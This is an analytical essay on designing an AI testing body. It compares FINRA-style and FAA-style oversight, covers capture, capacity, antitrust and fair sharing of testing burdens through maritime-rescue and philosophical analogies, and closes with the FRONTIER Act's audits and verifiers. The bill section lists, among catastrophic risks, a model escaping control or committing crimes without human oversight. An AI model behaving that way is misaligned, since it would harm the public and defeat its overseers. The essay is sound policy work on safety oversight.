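FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' national association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private non-profit organisation, but it has four features that an ordinary trade association lacks.

First, federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. Second, members must pay fees, which depend on such things as their revenue, how many brokers they employ and how much they trade. Third, FINRA must submit its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which invites public comments and then approves or rejects them, although some routine changes take effect at once. Fourth, FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

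Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat only because the law generally requires a brokerage to be a member to deal with the public. A company that leaves a voluntary association can carry on as before.

#### FINRA's record

FINRA has fined large firms. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, a record at the time. But it has also missed enormous frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a member brokerage. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff hesitated partly because they thought the certificates, issued by a bank in Antigua, might not be securities and so might lie outside their authority.

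Bernard Madoff's firm was also a member, and the examiners did not uncover his fraud either. This is a weak argument for a government agency, because the SEC's own inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff and had never investigated them competently.

Ordinary misconduct is a better guide to FINRA's daily work than two famous frauds. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used records published by FINRA and found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those lost their jobs after it came to light, but 44% of the dismissed advisers found work in the industry within a year. Most offenders therefore stayed in the industry even though FINRA had made their records public.

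The Stanford case matters most for AI, because a testing body with a narrow remit could hesitate in the same way.

### From a White House plan to a private authority

The Trump administration was already interested in Hassabis's idea. On 17 July, three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order, but it was dropped.

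*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft had too little support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. 李 also reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would go any further.

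On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to set it up without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

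Most of what is known about the Authority comes from The Information's unnamed sources. According to 李's summary, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what developers must do to keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some wanted it to supplement the tests that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, already runs, because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up.

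That choice affects what kind of organisation the Authority would be. If it only writes standards and accredits auditors, developers could go on hiring and paying their own testers, an arrangement that caused problems in Gujarat. If it tests models itself, it will need access to every leading company's unreleased work and a far larger budget than a standards committee's.

The working group had discussed candidates to lead it, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. The field is so small that Barnes might have to advise on accrediting auditors when METR is one of the obvious applicants.

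The Authority does not appear to have launched. Some reports in October claimed that it had, but they came only from aggregators, and the companies have not announced a launch. It could still launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, the target The Information reported. Meanwhile, the companies have made voluntary commitments with the White House that address some of the same issues, including the December promise to hire external auditors.

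### Capture by industry and pressure from politicians

Critics usually accuse an industry-funded body of working for the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI officials of the NSA and NIST, compares such a body to the credit rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 crisis. To guard against this, FINRA must have more public governors than industry ones. But the article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire interests of their own and their majority no longer offers much protection.

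The problem would be worse for an AI body because it would have fewer members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can offend most of them without worrying about its budget. If five AI developers contributed equally, each would supply a fifth of the money. A legally required fee would stop a developer from withdrawing its share in protest, but the Authority, as reported, would have no law requiring one.

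The article mainly proposes separating three jobs from the start: writing the standards, building the testing tools, and running the evaluations. Only neutral funders would pay for the standards, but companies could fund shared tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. This is sensible because a company gains more from a lenient definition of "safe" than from a badly built testing tool. The separation is incomplete, though, because whoever builds the tools decides what is easy to measure, and the people who write the standards may settle for that.

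A government agency does not depend on developers for money, but they can still influence it, as the House committee's findings about FAA managers show. It is also more exposed to pressure from the president, as the removal of CAISI's director showed. If it had the power to block releases, it could punish a company that the White House disliked. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

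Amodei anticipates this objection. His plan would confine the agency to four risks, and Anthropic's framework adds equal treatment of equally capable models and a fast appeal to the courts. These safeguards would make a politically motivated ban harder but do less to prevent politically motivated leniency, because a company that benefits from a lenient test has no reason to appeal, and the people at risk may never hear about it.

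FINRA's structure puts a private board between the government and the firms, so a president can't dismiss FINRA's staff directly. But the SEC oversees the board, and a president appoints the SEC's members. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, another agency that Congress designed to be independent. Federal oversight of an AI body would probably bring some political pressure. The companies' plan avoids that pressure by leaving out federal oversight, so only the companies could correct the Authority if it goes wrong.

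### Speed and staffing

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA certified it in 2017. AI developers release new models every few months, so an agency that worked at the FAA's usual pace would still be testing models after newer ones had replaced them.

A deadline such as Hassabis's 30 days solves this only if the body has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI that would let a developer go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. The Institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

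Suppose the body has three teams that each take a month to test a model, and developers submit 30 models a year. The teams can test 36 a year, but if submissions arrive at random, averaging 2.5 a month, about one month in four will bring more than three. In those months, at least one model would be released untested, or its developer would have to wait. Since competitors often launch at about the same time, such months would probably be more common in practice.

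The Institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster than building a market of private assessors. That seems right as long as the number of developers stays small and the government can pay for the staff, which it has not done so far.

A FINRA-style body could pay higher salaries and hire faster than a government agency, but copying FINRA's procedure for approving rules would slow it down. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, can take up to 240 days to decide on a proposed rule. Hassabis wants the tests updated about every three months, so two newer versions could be ready before the overseer had ruled on the first. Publishing the tests for public comment would also let developers read the questions. It would be better for the overseer to approve the general method and the pass mark, and let the body change the questions.

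### Power to punish

Stan notes that the Authority's power to enforce its standards is still undefined. It could publish the names of developers that ignore its standards or withdraw their accreditation. That might matter to insurers and to banks and hospitals choosing a model. It would matter less to a company whose customers mostly want the most capable model.

Fines would have to be much larger than FINRA's. If a developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a month's review, a fine like Robinhood's $70 million would not deter it, even if it were certain to be fined. Anthropic's framework therefore ties fines to a company's global revenue and lets the agency forbid new releases until the company has corrected the violation.

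A private body that could keep models off the market might also be unconstitutional. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation may not exercise that much power without government control. Hassabis's second phase would be open to the same challenge. The simplest solution is for the private body to test the model and make a recommendation, and for a federal agency to decide. Amodei's proposal, which lets private organisations do the testing, is close to this, so the compulsory versions of the two plans differ less than the labels "FAA" and "FINRA" suggest.

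### Competition law

Companies that run a safety body can use it to harm their competitors. In the early 1970s, an official of the leading maker of a safety device for boilers sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the society's safety code. He helped obtain a committee letter that made a rival's new device look unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law.

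Government supervision gives an industry body some protection from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas brokers, without giving the brokers reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the Exchange, partly because the SEC had no power to review such decisions. The Court later found the Exchange immune from an antitrust claim over brokers' commissions, which the SEC did supervise.

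Without a government supervisor, the Authority would be in a weaker position than FINRA. The Straits Times reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". The Authority could reduce the antitrust risk by publishing its standards, giving reasons for its decisions, hearing appeals, and keeping developers' employees out of decisions about rivals' models. These steps would not make it safe for the Authority to coordinate a slowdown, which Hassabis's body could do. An agreement among competitors to develop their products more slowly is much closer to what antitrust law forbids than an agreement on how to test them.

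### Secrets, allies and updates

Some difficulties would affect either design. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. The Council on Foreign Relations article also notes that its findings could be national security secrets, unlike those of a FINRA inspection. If intelligence agencies controlled the findings, the public would learn little from them. But a private body without security clearances couldn't test for the most sensitive dangers. Hassabis would leave some of that work to federal agencies and the National Laboratories, but the Authority would need the government to cooperate.

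Foreign governments might not trust an American body, particularly one that American companies paid for. In aviation, other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX, but after the second crash China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before it could fly again. Countries that depend on American AI models may likewise want their own tests, even if these repeat some of the work.

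It is also unclear what a certificate for an AI model would mean, since testers have no established standard to check against and models change after the test. In aviation, for example, Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as an amendment to an existing design, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed, and it underestimated the importance of one change. An AI testing body would need a rule for when an update requires a new test. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a new report when a model is materially more capable than their earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A testing body could use the same rule, but it would have to measure the change itself, since a developer in a hurry would be inclined to call it minor.

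## Fairness when the same party always carries the burden

Always assigning safety tests to the cheapest tester can be unfair over many tests. Suppose three developers can run a certain biology test equally well, but each run costs the first developer 2 units and the others 3. The first developer would then do all the work, and after 30 tests it would have spent 60 units while its rivals had spent nothing. This keeps the total cost as low as possible, but the most efficient developer bears all of it.

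Taking turns would spread the work but increase total spending. If each developer ran ten tests, they would spend 20, 30 and 30, for a total of 80 instead of 60.

A company can more easily accept an occasional expensive test when the next one may fall to another company. If the same company always runs the tests, everyone knows in advance who will pay, and the other companies can call for more tests without ever having to run one.

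### Who could complain

The best tester has a clear complaint under least-cost assignment, particularly if its rivals are worse only because they never invested in a biology team, since the rule then rewards that neglect.

If a government funds a permanent testing body, taxpayers can object that they are covering the costs of a profitable industry. British taxpayers can also object that other governments contribute too little, because Britain's institute is far better funded than its American counterpart and does much of its work on models built by American companies and used all over the world.

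Requiring every company to test its own models burdens small developers most, because much of the cost doesn't depend on the company's size. A $500,000 audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $5 million.

The first company whose model poses a new danger has a different complaint. It has to discover the danger and develop a test for it, which its rivals can then copy. If discovery and the first test cost 10 units and each copy costs 1, four rivals together pay only 4. Each company therefore has a reason to let another go first. But the leader usually sells the more capable model before its rivals do, so its complaint is weaker than that of a company that tests its rivals' models without pay.

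### Merchant ships and the duty to rescue

The law of the sea has long placed this kind of repeated burden on some parties. After the Titanic sank in 1912, governments agreed on the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS). Its current version requires a ship's master who learns that people are in distress, and is in a position to help, to go to them at full speed. Kilpatrick (2017), in *The 'Refugee Clause'*, explains that the duty makes no exception for commercial ships and does not promise payment. Governments are mainly responsible for organising rescues, but their coordination centres can call on whichever ships are nearby.

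Ships that sail near a dangerous migration route get these calls again and again. Kilpatrick cites reports of losses of up to $500,000 from one rescue that delayed a ship for a week. No international fund covers these losses. Under the law of salvage, a captain who saves a drifting ship can claim a reward from its owner, but in countries such as the United States a captain who saves only the people on board cannot. British law lets the government pay for saving life at its discretion, but the government has rarely done so and has never paid more than £250.

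The shipowner doesn't always bear the cost. In *Scaramanga v Stamp* (1880), an English court held that a ship may leave its route to save lives without breaking its contract with the cargo's owner. If the cargo is lost during such a detour, its owner or insurer may therefore have to absorb the loss. The court thought this fair because everyone who sends goods by sea depends on the same custom. It did not extend the protection to detours to save property, which the captain might make for profit.

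This spreads the cost among the people with a stake in one voyage, but not among all the ships and countries that benefit from the custom. Even for a single voyage, the contract may not make clear who pays for lost time. In 1979 the *Roachbank* picked up 293 Vietnamese people in the South China Sea, and Taiwan would not let the ship into port until its owner guaranteed that none of them would land. The ship lost nearly nine days, and its owner and the company hiring it had a legal dispute over who had to pay for the delay.

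Merchant ships have had to carry out more rescues at sea when governments have cut back their own. Italy's navy ran a rescue operation in the Mediterranean called Mare Nostrum, which cost €9 million a month and rescued about 150,000 people in a year, according to Seatrade Maritime. It ended in 2014, after Italy had asked other European countries to share the cost. Those countries replaced it with a smaller operation that concentrated on guarding the border. *When No One Answers the Call* (Clifton, 2021) reports that commercial ships carried out 30% of rescues on the central route in the first four months of 2015. Some had to take on as many as 500 people at once, according to gCaptain, though a cargo ship may have a crew of only about 20 and no doctor.

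A similar gap could open in AI testing if a government closed its testing body. The most capable developers or nonprofits would then probably face pressure to take over its work, even if no one offered to pay them.

### The *Maersk Etienne*

On 5 August 2020, Maltese authorities asked a Danish tanker, the *Maersk Etienne*, to help a small boat in distress, according to Maersk Tankers' *Maersk Etienne company statement*. The crew took 27 people aboard shortly before their boat sank. Malta then refused to let the tanker into its waters. The rescue had taken place in Tunisia's search and rescue region, but Tunisia refused too.

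The tanker waited 38 days. The rescued people, one of them pregnant, lived on deck because the ship had no room for passengers. Three jumped overboard in desperation, and the crew rescued them again. Gard's *The Maersk Etienne rescue highlights the difficulties in disembarking migrants* (2020), an account by the ship's insurer, describes how Malta eventually offered to let the group pass through its airport if a plane was waiting. But nobody knew where to send 27 people of at least five nationalities who had no papers. On 11 September the group moved to the *Mare Jonio*, a ship belonging to the Italian charity Mediterranea Saving Humans, which landed them in Sicily.

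Maersk has not published its losses. Clifton's figures suggest that a small tanker could earn about $3,800 a day in a very weak market and nearly $20,000 in a better one, so 38 idle days would cost roughly $144,000 to $760,000. Gard's policy covered food, medicine and the cost of the detour, but not lost earnings.

Maersk later paid the charity €125,000. Arab News' *Trial opens for Italian migrant rescuers, a legal first* reports that prosecutors have charged six people with aiding illegal immigration, arguing that the charity carried out the transfer for money. Maersk and the charity call the payment a donation made after the event. Amnesty International's *Italia* (2026) blames the long wait on the failure of every country involved to provide a safe place to land. According to Domani's *Processo Mare Jonio, il tribunale di Ragusa dispone la distruzione*, the presiding judge wants to focus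 on whether Italy authorised the landing and on the nature and timing of the payment. The court in Ragusa was still hearing the case on 20 October 2026, according to Radio Radicale's *Processo Pietro Marrone ed altri* (2026).

Whatever the court decides, the case is a good argument for agreeing on compensation in advance. When a company chooses whom to pay and how much, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is covering a helper's costs or buying a favour. An unplanned payment from a developer to an outside tester would raise the same doubt.

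#### A treaty meant to release ships quickly

Governments had already tried to prevent such delays. In 2001 Australia refused to let the Norwegian ship *Tampa* land 433 people it had rescued. In response to such problems, the International Maritime Organization adopted *Resolution MSC.153(78)* in 2004, which amended SOLAS from July 2006. Governments must now cooperate to release a rescuing ship with "minimum further deviation" from its voyage. The government in charge of the search and rescue region is mainly responsible for making sure that this happens and that the survivors reach a place of safety.

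The amendment doesn't clearly require any particular country to let people land, so it didn't free the *Maersk Etienne*. Clifton adds that Malta had objected to the 2004 changes and was arguably not bound by them. The master therefore has a clear, immediate duty, while governments can argue about theirs for weeks. Cyprus Mail's *UNHCR and shipping chiefs demand concrete action to prevent sea wrecks* (2026) describes a revised guide to everyone's duties, which the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the IMO and the shipping industry issued in May 2026. Such a guide can clarify those duties, but it can't make a government accept the people on board.

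An unfair burden can also leave fewer people willing to help. Clifton cites reports in the shipping press that some ships turn off their radios and tracking systems on the central Mediterranean route so that nobody can send them to a rescue. Gard wrote in 2020 that it had received no reports of ships ignoring people in distress, so nobody knows how common this is. The evidence that captains have changed where they take survivors is firmer. Between 2011 and 2018, only one commercial ship returned people to Libya, where they risked inhumane treatment, but at least 30 did so in the next few years. Developers that regularly had to test other companies' models might similarly do quick, superficial tests.

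### Repaying shipowners in the South China Sea

In the early 1980s, UNHCR tried to make rescues at sea less expensive for merchant ships. These ships had been rescuing about 14,000 Vietnamese refugees a year, but in February 1983 they rescued nobody. UNHCR's *Problems Related to the Rescue of Asylum-Seekers in Distress at Sea* (1983) reports that shipowners feared the cost of delays, and that new hiring contracts made them pay rescue costs their customers had previously covered. Ports in the region also let refugees land only if another country promised to take them in. That was usually the country where the ship was registered, so a small country with many registered ships could face a heavy burden.

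The agency addressed the two problems separately. It set up a pool of places for refugees, and countries each contributed a fixed number a year. As long as the pool had places left, no country had to take more than its contribution, however many people its ships rescued. By July 1985, 15 countries had offered almost 3,000 places. Seven of them were not major shipping nations, according to UNHCR's *Problems Related to the Rescue of Asylum-Seekers at Sea* (1985).

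UNHCR also repaid shipowners. Before June 1985 it covered $5 a day for each refugee, plus some of the expense of landing them. From then on it covered all costs directly related to a rescue, normally up to $20,000. It asked shipowners' insurers to check all but the simplest claims, which came with pages from the captain's log.

The results were encouraging, but they don't prove that the money worked. Ships rescued 2,172 refugees in 1984 and 3,018 in 1985, an increase of 39%, according to *Rescue at Sea*, a table comparing the two years. But the same table implies that rescues in the first four months, before either scheme began, had already risen 38%, from 258 to 355, although this figure rests on only a handful of ships. The agency had also been sending captains radio appeals and letters of thanks. UNHCR acknowledged that none of the rescuing captains it had interviewed had heard of the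 pool, though it thought shorter delays in port might have influenced shipowners. Some shipping lines in participating countries also told their ships to stop avoiding areas where refugees were likely to be.

### Which state should intervene?

Philosophers have had a similar debate about armed intervention to stop mass killing. James Pattison, in *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), argues that the duty to intervene falls on the most legitimate intervener. Legitimacy, in his account, depends mainly on how effective the intervener is likely to be, but also on its conduct in war and the wishes of both its own citizens and the people it hopes to save. Few countries can move an army quickly to another continent, so on this view the same few would have to act nearly every time.

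The main argument for letting the same party always carry the burden is that the people in danger matter more than a fair division of work among their rescuers. If only one country can stop a massacre, the fact that it also stopped the last one is a poor reason to let people die. But unfairness can make this arrangement less effective over time, because that country's citizens may eventually refuse to keep sending soldiers, and other countries can save money by keeping their own armies too weak to be called on.

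A standing international force would spread the burden and deploy faster than one that relied on countries volunteering troops. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council authorised 5,500 peacekeepers, but governments took nearly six months to provide them, and by then the genocide was over. Pattison favours a standing UN force in the long run. It would need a large budget and a decision-making process that its members trusted. A force of a few thousand could not fight a major war, so the strongest countries would still have to handle the hardest cases alone.

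UN peacekeeping partly separates funding the work from doing it. All member states owe contributions based mainly on their wealth, and the UN reimburses governments about $1,400 a month for each soldier they send. Most of the soldiers come from poorer countries such as Nepal, Rwanda and Bangladesh. The payment covers much of the expense, but it doesn't spread the risk of being killed. AI testing has fewer burdens that money can't cover. A payment can cover staff and computing, though it may not make up for keeping a company's few biosecurity experts away from its own models.

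### Fair shares and dumped burdens

Suppose two children are drowning and two adults could each easily save one. One adult walks away. Does the other have to save both?

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the duty to help others never requires anyone to give up more than they would if everyone did their part. Murphy sees helping as a shared project, so people who do their share shouldn't have to sacrifice more because others refuse. But this implies that the adult who stayed at the pond had no duty to save the second child, which is hard to accept. A defender of Murphy could say that leaving the child would reveal a terrible character even if it broke no duty, but most people would probably think it was also wrong.

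Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that doing more than a fair share is unfair but blames the people who shirk, not the moral rule that someone should step in. On this view, the adult who walked away has wronged both the child, who was abandoned, and the other adult, who has to do extra work. The remaining adult should still save the second child, and the one who left is still responsible for not helping.

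Finley also considers a case in which no single shirker seems to make a difference. Six children are drowning, and each of three adults can save two easily and three at most. One adult saves three while the others do nothing. Each of the others can say, "If I had helped, you would still have had to save three." Finley replies that a candidate's supporters all contribute to a large victory even though no single vote decided it, and people who leave a burden to others can share responsibility for it in the same way. Several developers that refused to fund a shared testing body could make the same excuse, because the body might still be short of money if only one of them paid. Finley's reply would apply to them too.

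David Miller takes a position between these two. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, he argues that justice doesn't require rescuers to take on other people's shares, but that a humanitarian duty sometimes does.

Finley's view fits emergencies better than Murphy's, because it doesn't make the victim suffer for someone else's selfishness. But Finley doesn't say how much extra work a willing rescuer must take on, which is what a developer or a taxpayer would most want to know. The philosopher L. J. Cohen also raised the risk that people will be tempted to do nothing if they know others will make up for it. Finley answers that they would still be doing wrong, but accepts that this may not remove the temptation.

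Governments can avoid much of this dispute in safety testing because most tests are predictable. A government has months to make a reluctant developer pay, whereas people at a pond rescue have no time to make others contribute. Deciding who must cover the missing share becomes urgent only if the government has failed to make everyone contribute, or if a dangerous model appears unexpectedly.

### When the party created the risk

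Murphy, Finley and Miller write mainly about people who did nothing to cause the emergency. But a developer testing its own model is more like the owner of an overloaded boat than a captain who happens to find the boat sinking.

A developer can't reasonably complain that it always has to pay for tests of its own models. It keeps paying because it keeps building models that might be dangerous, and the amount doesn't depend on what its rivals do. If it skips a test and a public institute runs it instead, the developer should repay the whole cost, not just an equal share. Causation is one of Miller's grounds for responsibility, and it gives a similar answer.

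Developers can still object that they didn't create the risk alone. Criminals choose to misuse models, other companies publish methods that make models more capable, and the public benefits from the products. These are reasons for some public funding, particularly for research into dangers that many models share, but they are less convincing reasons for taxpayers to pay for a routine test of one company's product.

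The arguments about fair shares apply more directly when a company has to test a rival's model, or pay more into a common fund because another company has refused to contribute. They also apply when the developer can no longer pay, for example if it publishes a model's weights and then goes bankrupt, leaving others to find out what the model can do.

American law on toxic waste deals with a similar problem. Under the Superfund programme, which began in 1980, the government can make polluters pay to clean up a site. When it couldn't find a polluter who could pay, it originally covered the cost largely from taxes on oil and chemical companies. Those taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers gradually took over most of that cost until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022. An AI levy could likewise pay for testing abandoned models. Most companies paying it would have had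 nothing to do with those models, but they profit from the same industry, so they are more closely connected to the problem than the average taxpayer.

### Paying for work that someone else does

The most capable tester can do the work without bearing the whole cost. In the example of 30 biology tests, the first developer could run them all for 60 and each of its two rivals could pay it 20, so each company would bear a cost of 20. Compared with taking turns, the first developer would be no worse off and each rival would save 10. This is better than taking turns as long as the first developer's tests are as good as the others' and arranging the payments costs less than 20 in total.

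A levy is the simplest way to pay for a body that tests many models. It can be a share of each company's revenue or research spending, or a charge for each model. American drug companies pay more than $4 million when they ask the Food and Drug Administration to review most new drugs, though a small company can apply to have the fee waived for its first drug.

Compensation suits work that is harder to predict, such as discovering a new danger. American pesticide law offers a precedent. A company that wants to sell a pesticide can rely on safety studies a competitor has already submitted if it offers to pay for them. The competitor usually gets ten years of exclusive use for studies of a new ingredient, then must share them for a price. If the two companies can't agree on the price, arbitrators set it. An AI version should leave out the exclusive period, because a delay in using a good safety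 test could expose the public to danger. Developers could use the test immediately and pay for it later.

A compensation fund would have to check developers' claims, as UNHCR recognised when it sent shipowners' bills through their insurers. It would also have to decide which losses to cover. If it paid for staff and computing but not for a delayed launch, a developer that found a serious danger could still lose far more than it recovered. But paying for every lost sale would be very expensive and would protect companies from the ordinary consequences of building unsafe products.

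Rotation is more useful when money can't easily make up for a burden, such as the loss of scarce experts. It also keeps several organisations in practice. But the party whose turn it is may be poorly suited to the test, and rotation doesn't spread the cost of an unusually expensive year. The European Union had this cost problem with its battlegroups, military units that member countries have taken turns keeping on standby since 2007. The countries on duty had to pay most of the cost of any deployment, which gave them a strong reason to oppose one. The EU did not send a battlegroup into action in the first 15 years. Disagreements over foreign policy also contributed, but a rota for AI testers should still come with a common fund.

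### Dividing the cost of a test facility

Suppose three developers need secure computers and laboratories for testing. Separate facilities would cost the small developer 2, the medium one 5 and the large one 11, for a total of 18. The large developer's facility can serve all three, so they build only that one and save 7.

An equal split would charge each developer 3.67. The small developer would object, because it could build everything it needs for 2. A fairer method, which economists have used to divide the cost of airport runways among small and large aircraft, is to share each part of the facility among the developers that need it:

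1. All three need the first 2, so each pays 0.67.
2. The medium and large developers need the next 3, so each pays another 1.50.
3. Only the large developer needs the last 6, so it pays all of that.

| Developer | Own facility | Equal split | Each part shared by its users | If the small developer doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Medium | 5 | 3.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
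| Large | 11 | 3.67 | 8.17 | 8.50 |

The shares in the fourth column add up to 11, allowing for rounding. Every developer pays less than it would alone, and no two could save money by leaving to build a facility together. The small and medium developers, for example, pay 2.83 between them, while a facility for those two would cost 5. The large developer pays the most but saves 2.83 compared with building its own.

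The last column shows the burden dumped on the others if the small developer uses the facility but refuses to pay. Each of them has to pay 0.33 more. On Murphy's view they would owe only their original shares, leaving the facility 0.67 short. On Finley's view they should probably pay the difference, since it is small, and could fairly complain to the small developer.

The method works less well if developers can hide what they need. The medium developer would save 1.50 by claiming it needed only the smallest facility and then using the larger one. An outside body could set each company's category from the abilities of its models instead of asking the company. The example covers only the cost of building. If one developer carries out tests for the rest, the others should also pay for its staff.

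It might be unwise to let the large developer run the facility just because it needs the most space. Its rivals would depend on it for access, and it could give its own models the best testing dates before a launch. A neutral operator would prevent this and could divide the costs in the same way.

### Do testing duties protect large companies?

Critics of compulsory testing argue that it would shield the largest AI companies from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has accused the leading developers of using safety rules to keep competitors out. The companies that signed the White House accord in September already had safety teams and used outside evaluators, so a law based on the accord would require little new spending from them. A new competitor would have to set up both from scratch.

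Critics can point to evidence from other regulations. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that soon after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, European websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%, and were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. Concentration in the suppliers' market rose by about 17%. The law applied to suppliers of every size, yet the largest gained market share. This shows that a regulation can help large firms without singling them out, although this law may have improved privacy enough to justify the loss of competition.

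The usual reply is to exempt companies below a certain size, as Anthropic's own proposal does. This would answer most of the complaint about fixed costs. It would also make large companies' support for testing look less like an attempt to exclude start-ups, although testing requirements could still slow a rival about to cross the size threshold.

Thresholds can also discourage companies from growing. In France, companies have to meet many extra labour regulations once they have 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of French firms just below that size, which suggests that some chose not to grow. A gradual charge would discourage growth less. If developers paid 1% of their revenue above $500 million, a company that grew from $499 million to $510 million would owe $100,000 rather than the full price of a testing programme.

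A more serious problem is that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with 30 employees could train a biology model and publish its weights. Exempting the start-up from testing because it is small would leave the public exposed to the model's risks, and large developers could reasonably complain that they had to pay to test similar models.

It would be better to use different thresholds for testing and paying. Whether a model needs a test should depend on what it might be able to do, and how much its developer pays should depend partly on what the developer can afford. A levy on larger companies could cover a start-up's test. This would cost the larger companies a little more but weaken the accusation that they support testing to keep competitors out.

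## Laws and accords that divide the work

Almost every law, bill or accord on AI testing divides the duties among several parties. Usually the developer tests its own model, an outsider checks part of the work, and a government can intervene if the danger is serious enough. The texts differ mainly in what the outsider checks and who has to act on the findings.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is the most detailed American plan for sharing out the work. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has two size classes, both based on the previous three years:

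- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

A developer of such models that is too small for either class would still have to publish a report with each new model, including the results of any risk assessments, and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. One sponsor said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But a company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions to fall into either class, so one that spent $10 billion on a powerful model could stay out of both by not selling anything yet.

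#### The framework and the annual audit

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The framework would set out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer tests for them, and how it decides whether to release the model or let its own staff use it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements, but the developer would choose its own pass marks within them.

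The developer would choose and pay an outside auditor to check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, although the developer could restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The developer would then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

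This audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good. A developer that set its threshold for biological weapons far too high and kept to it could pass every year.

#### Licensed verifiers

Only very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), to judge whether their precautions are adequate. At least every six months, the verifier would report on the developer's framework, its monitoring and its handling of the risks it finds, including risks from models that only the developer's own staff use. The verifier would send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one.

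The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that response was enough. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. These resemble the rechecks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require them to be done regularly or at random.

The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that promised $50 billion in benefits would pass if the chance of it causing a $10 trillion catastrophe was below 0.5%. With $100 billion in benefits, the limit would rise to 1%. The developer knows most about the likely benefits and gains from exaggerating them, so the verifier would have to check sales forecasts as well as safety tests. It would also have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against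 a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that.

None of this requires an outside test before each release. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risk, and must state in its report on each new model how far they took part. A developer that launches a model every two months could release two or three between one verifier's report and the next.

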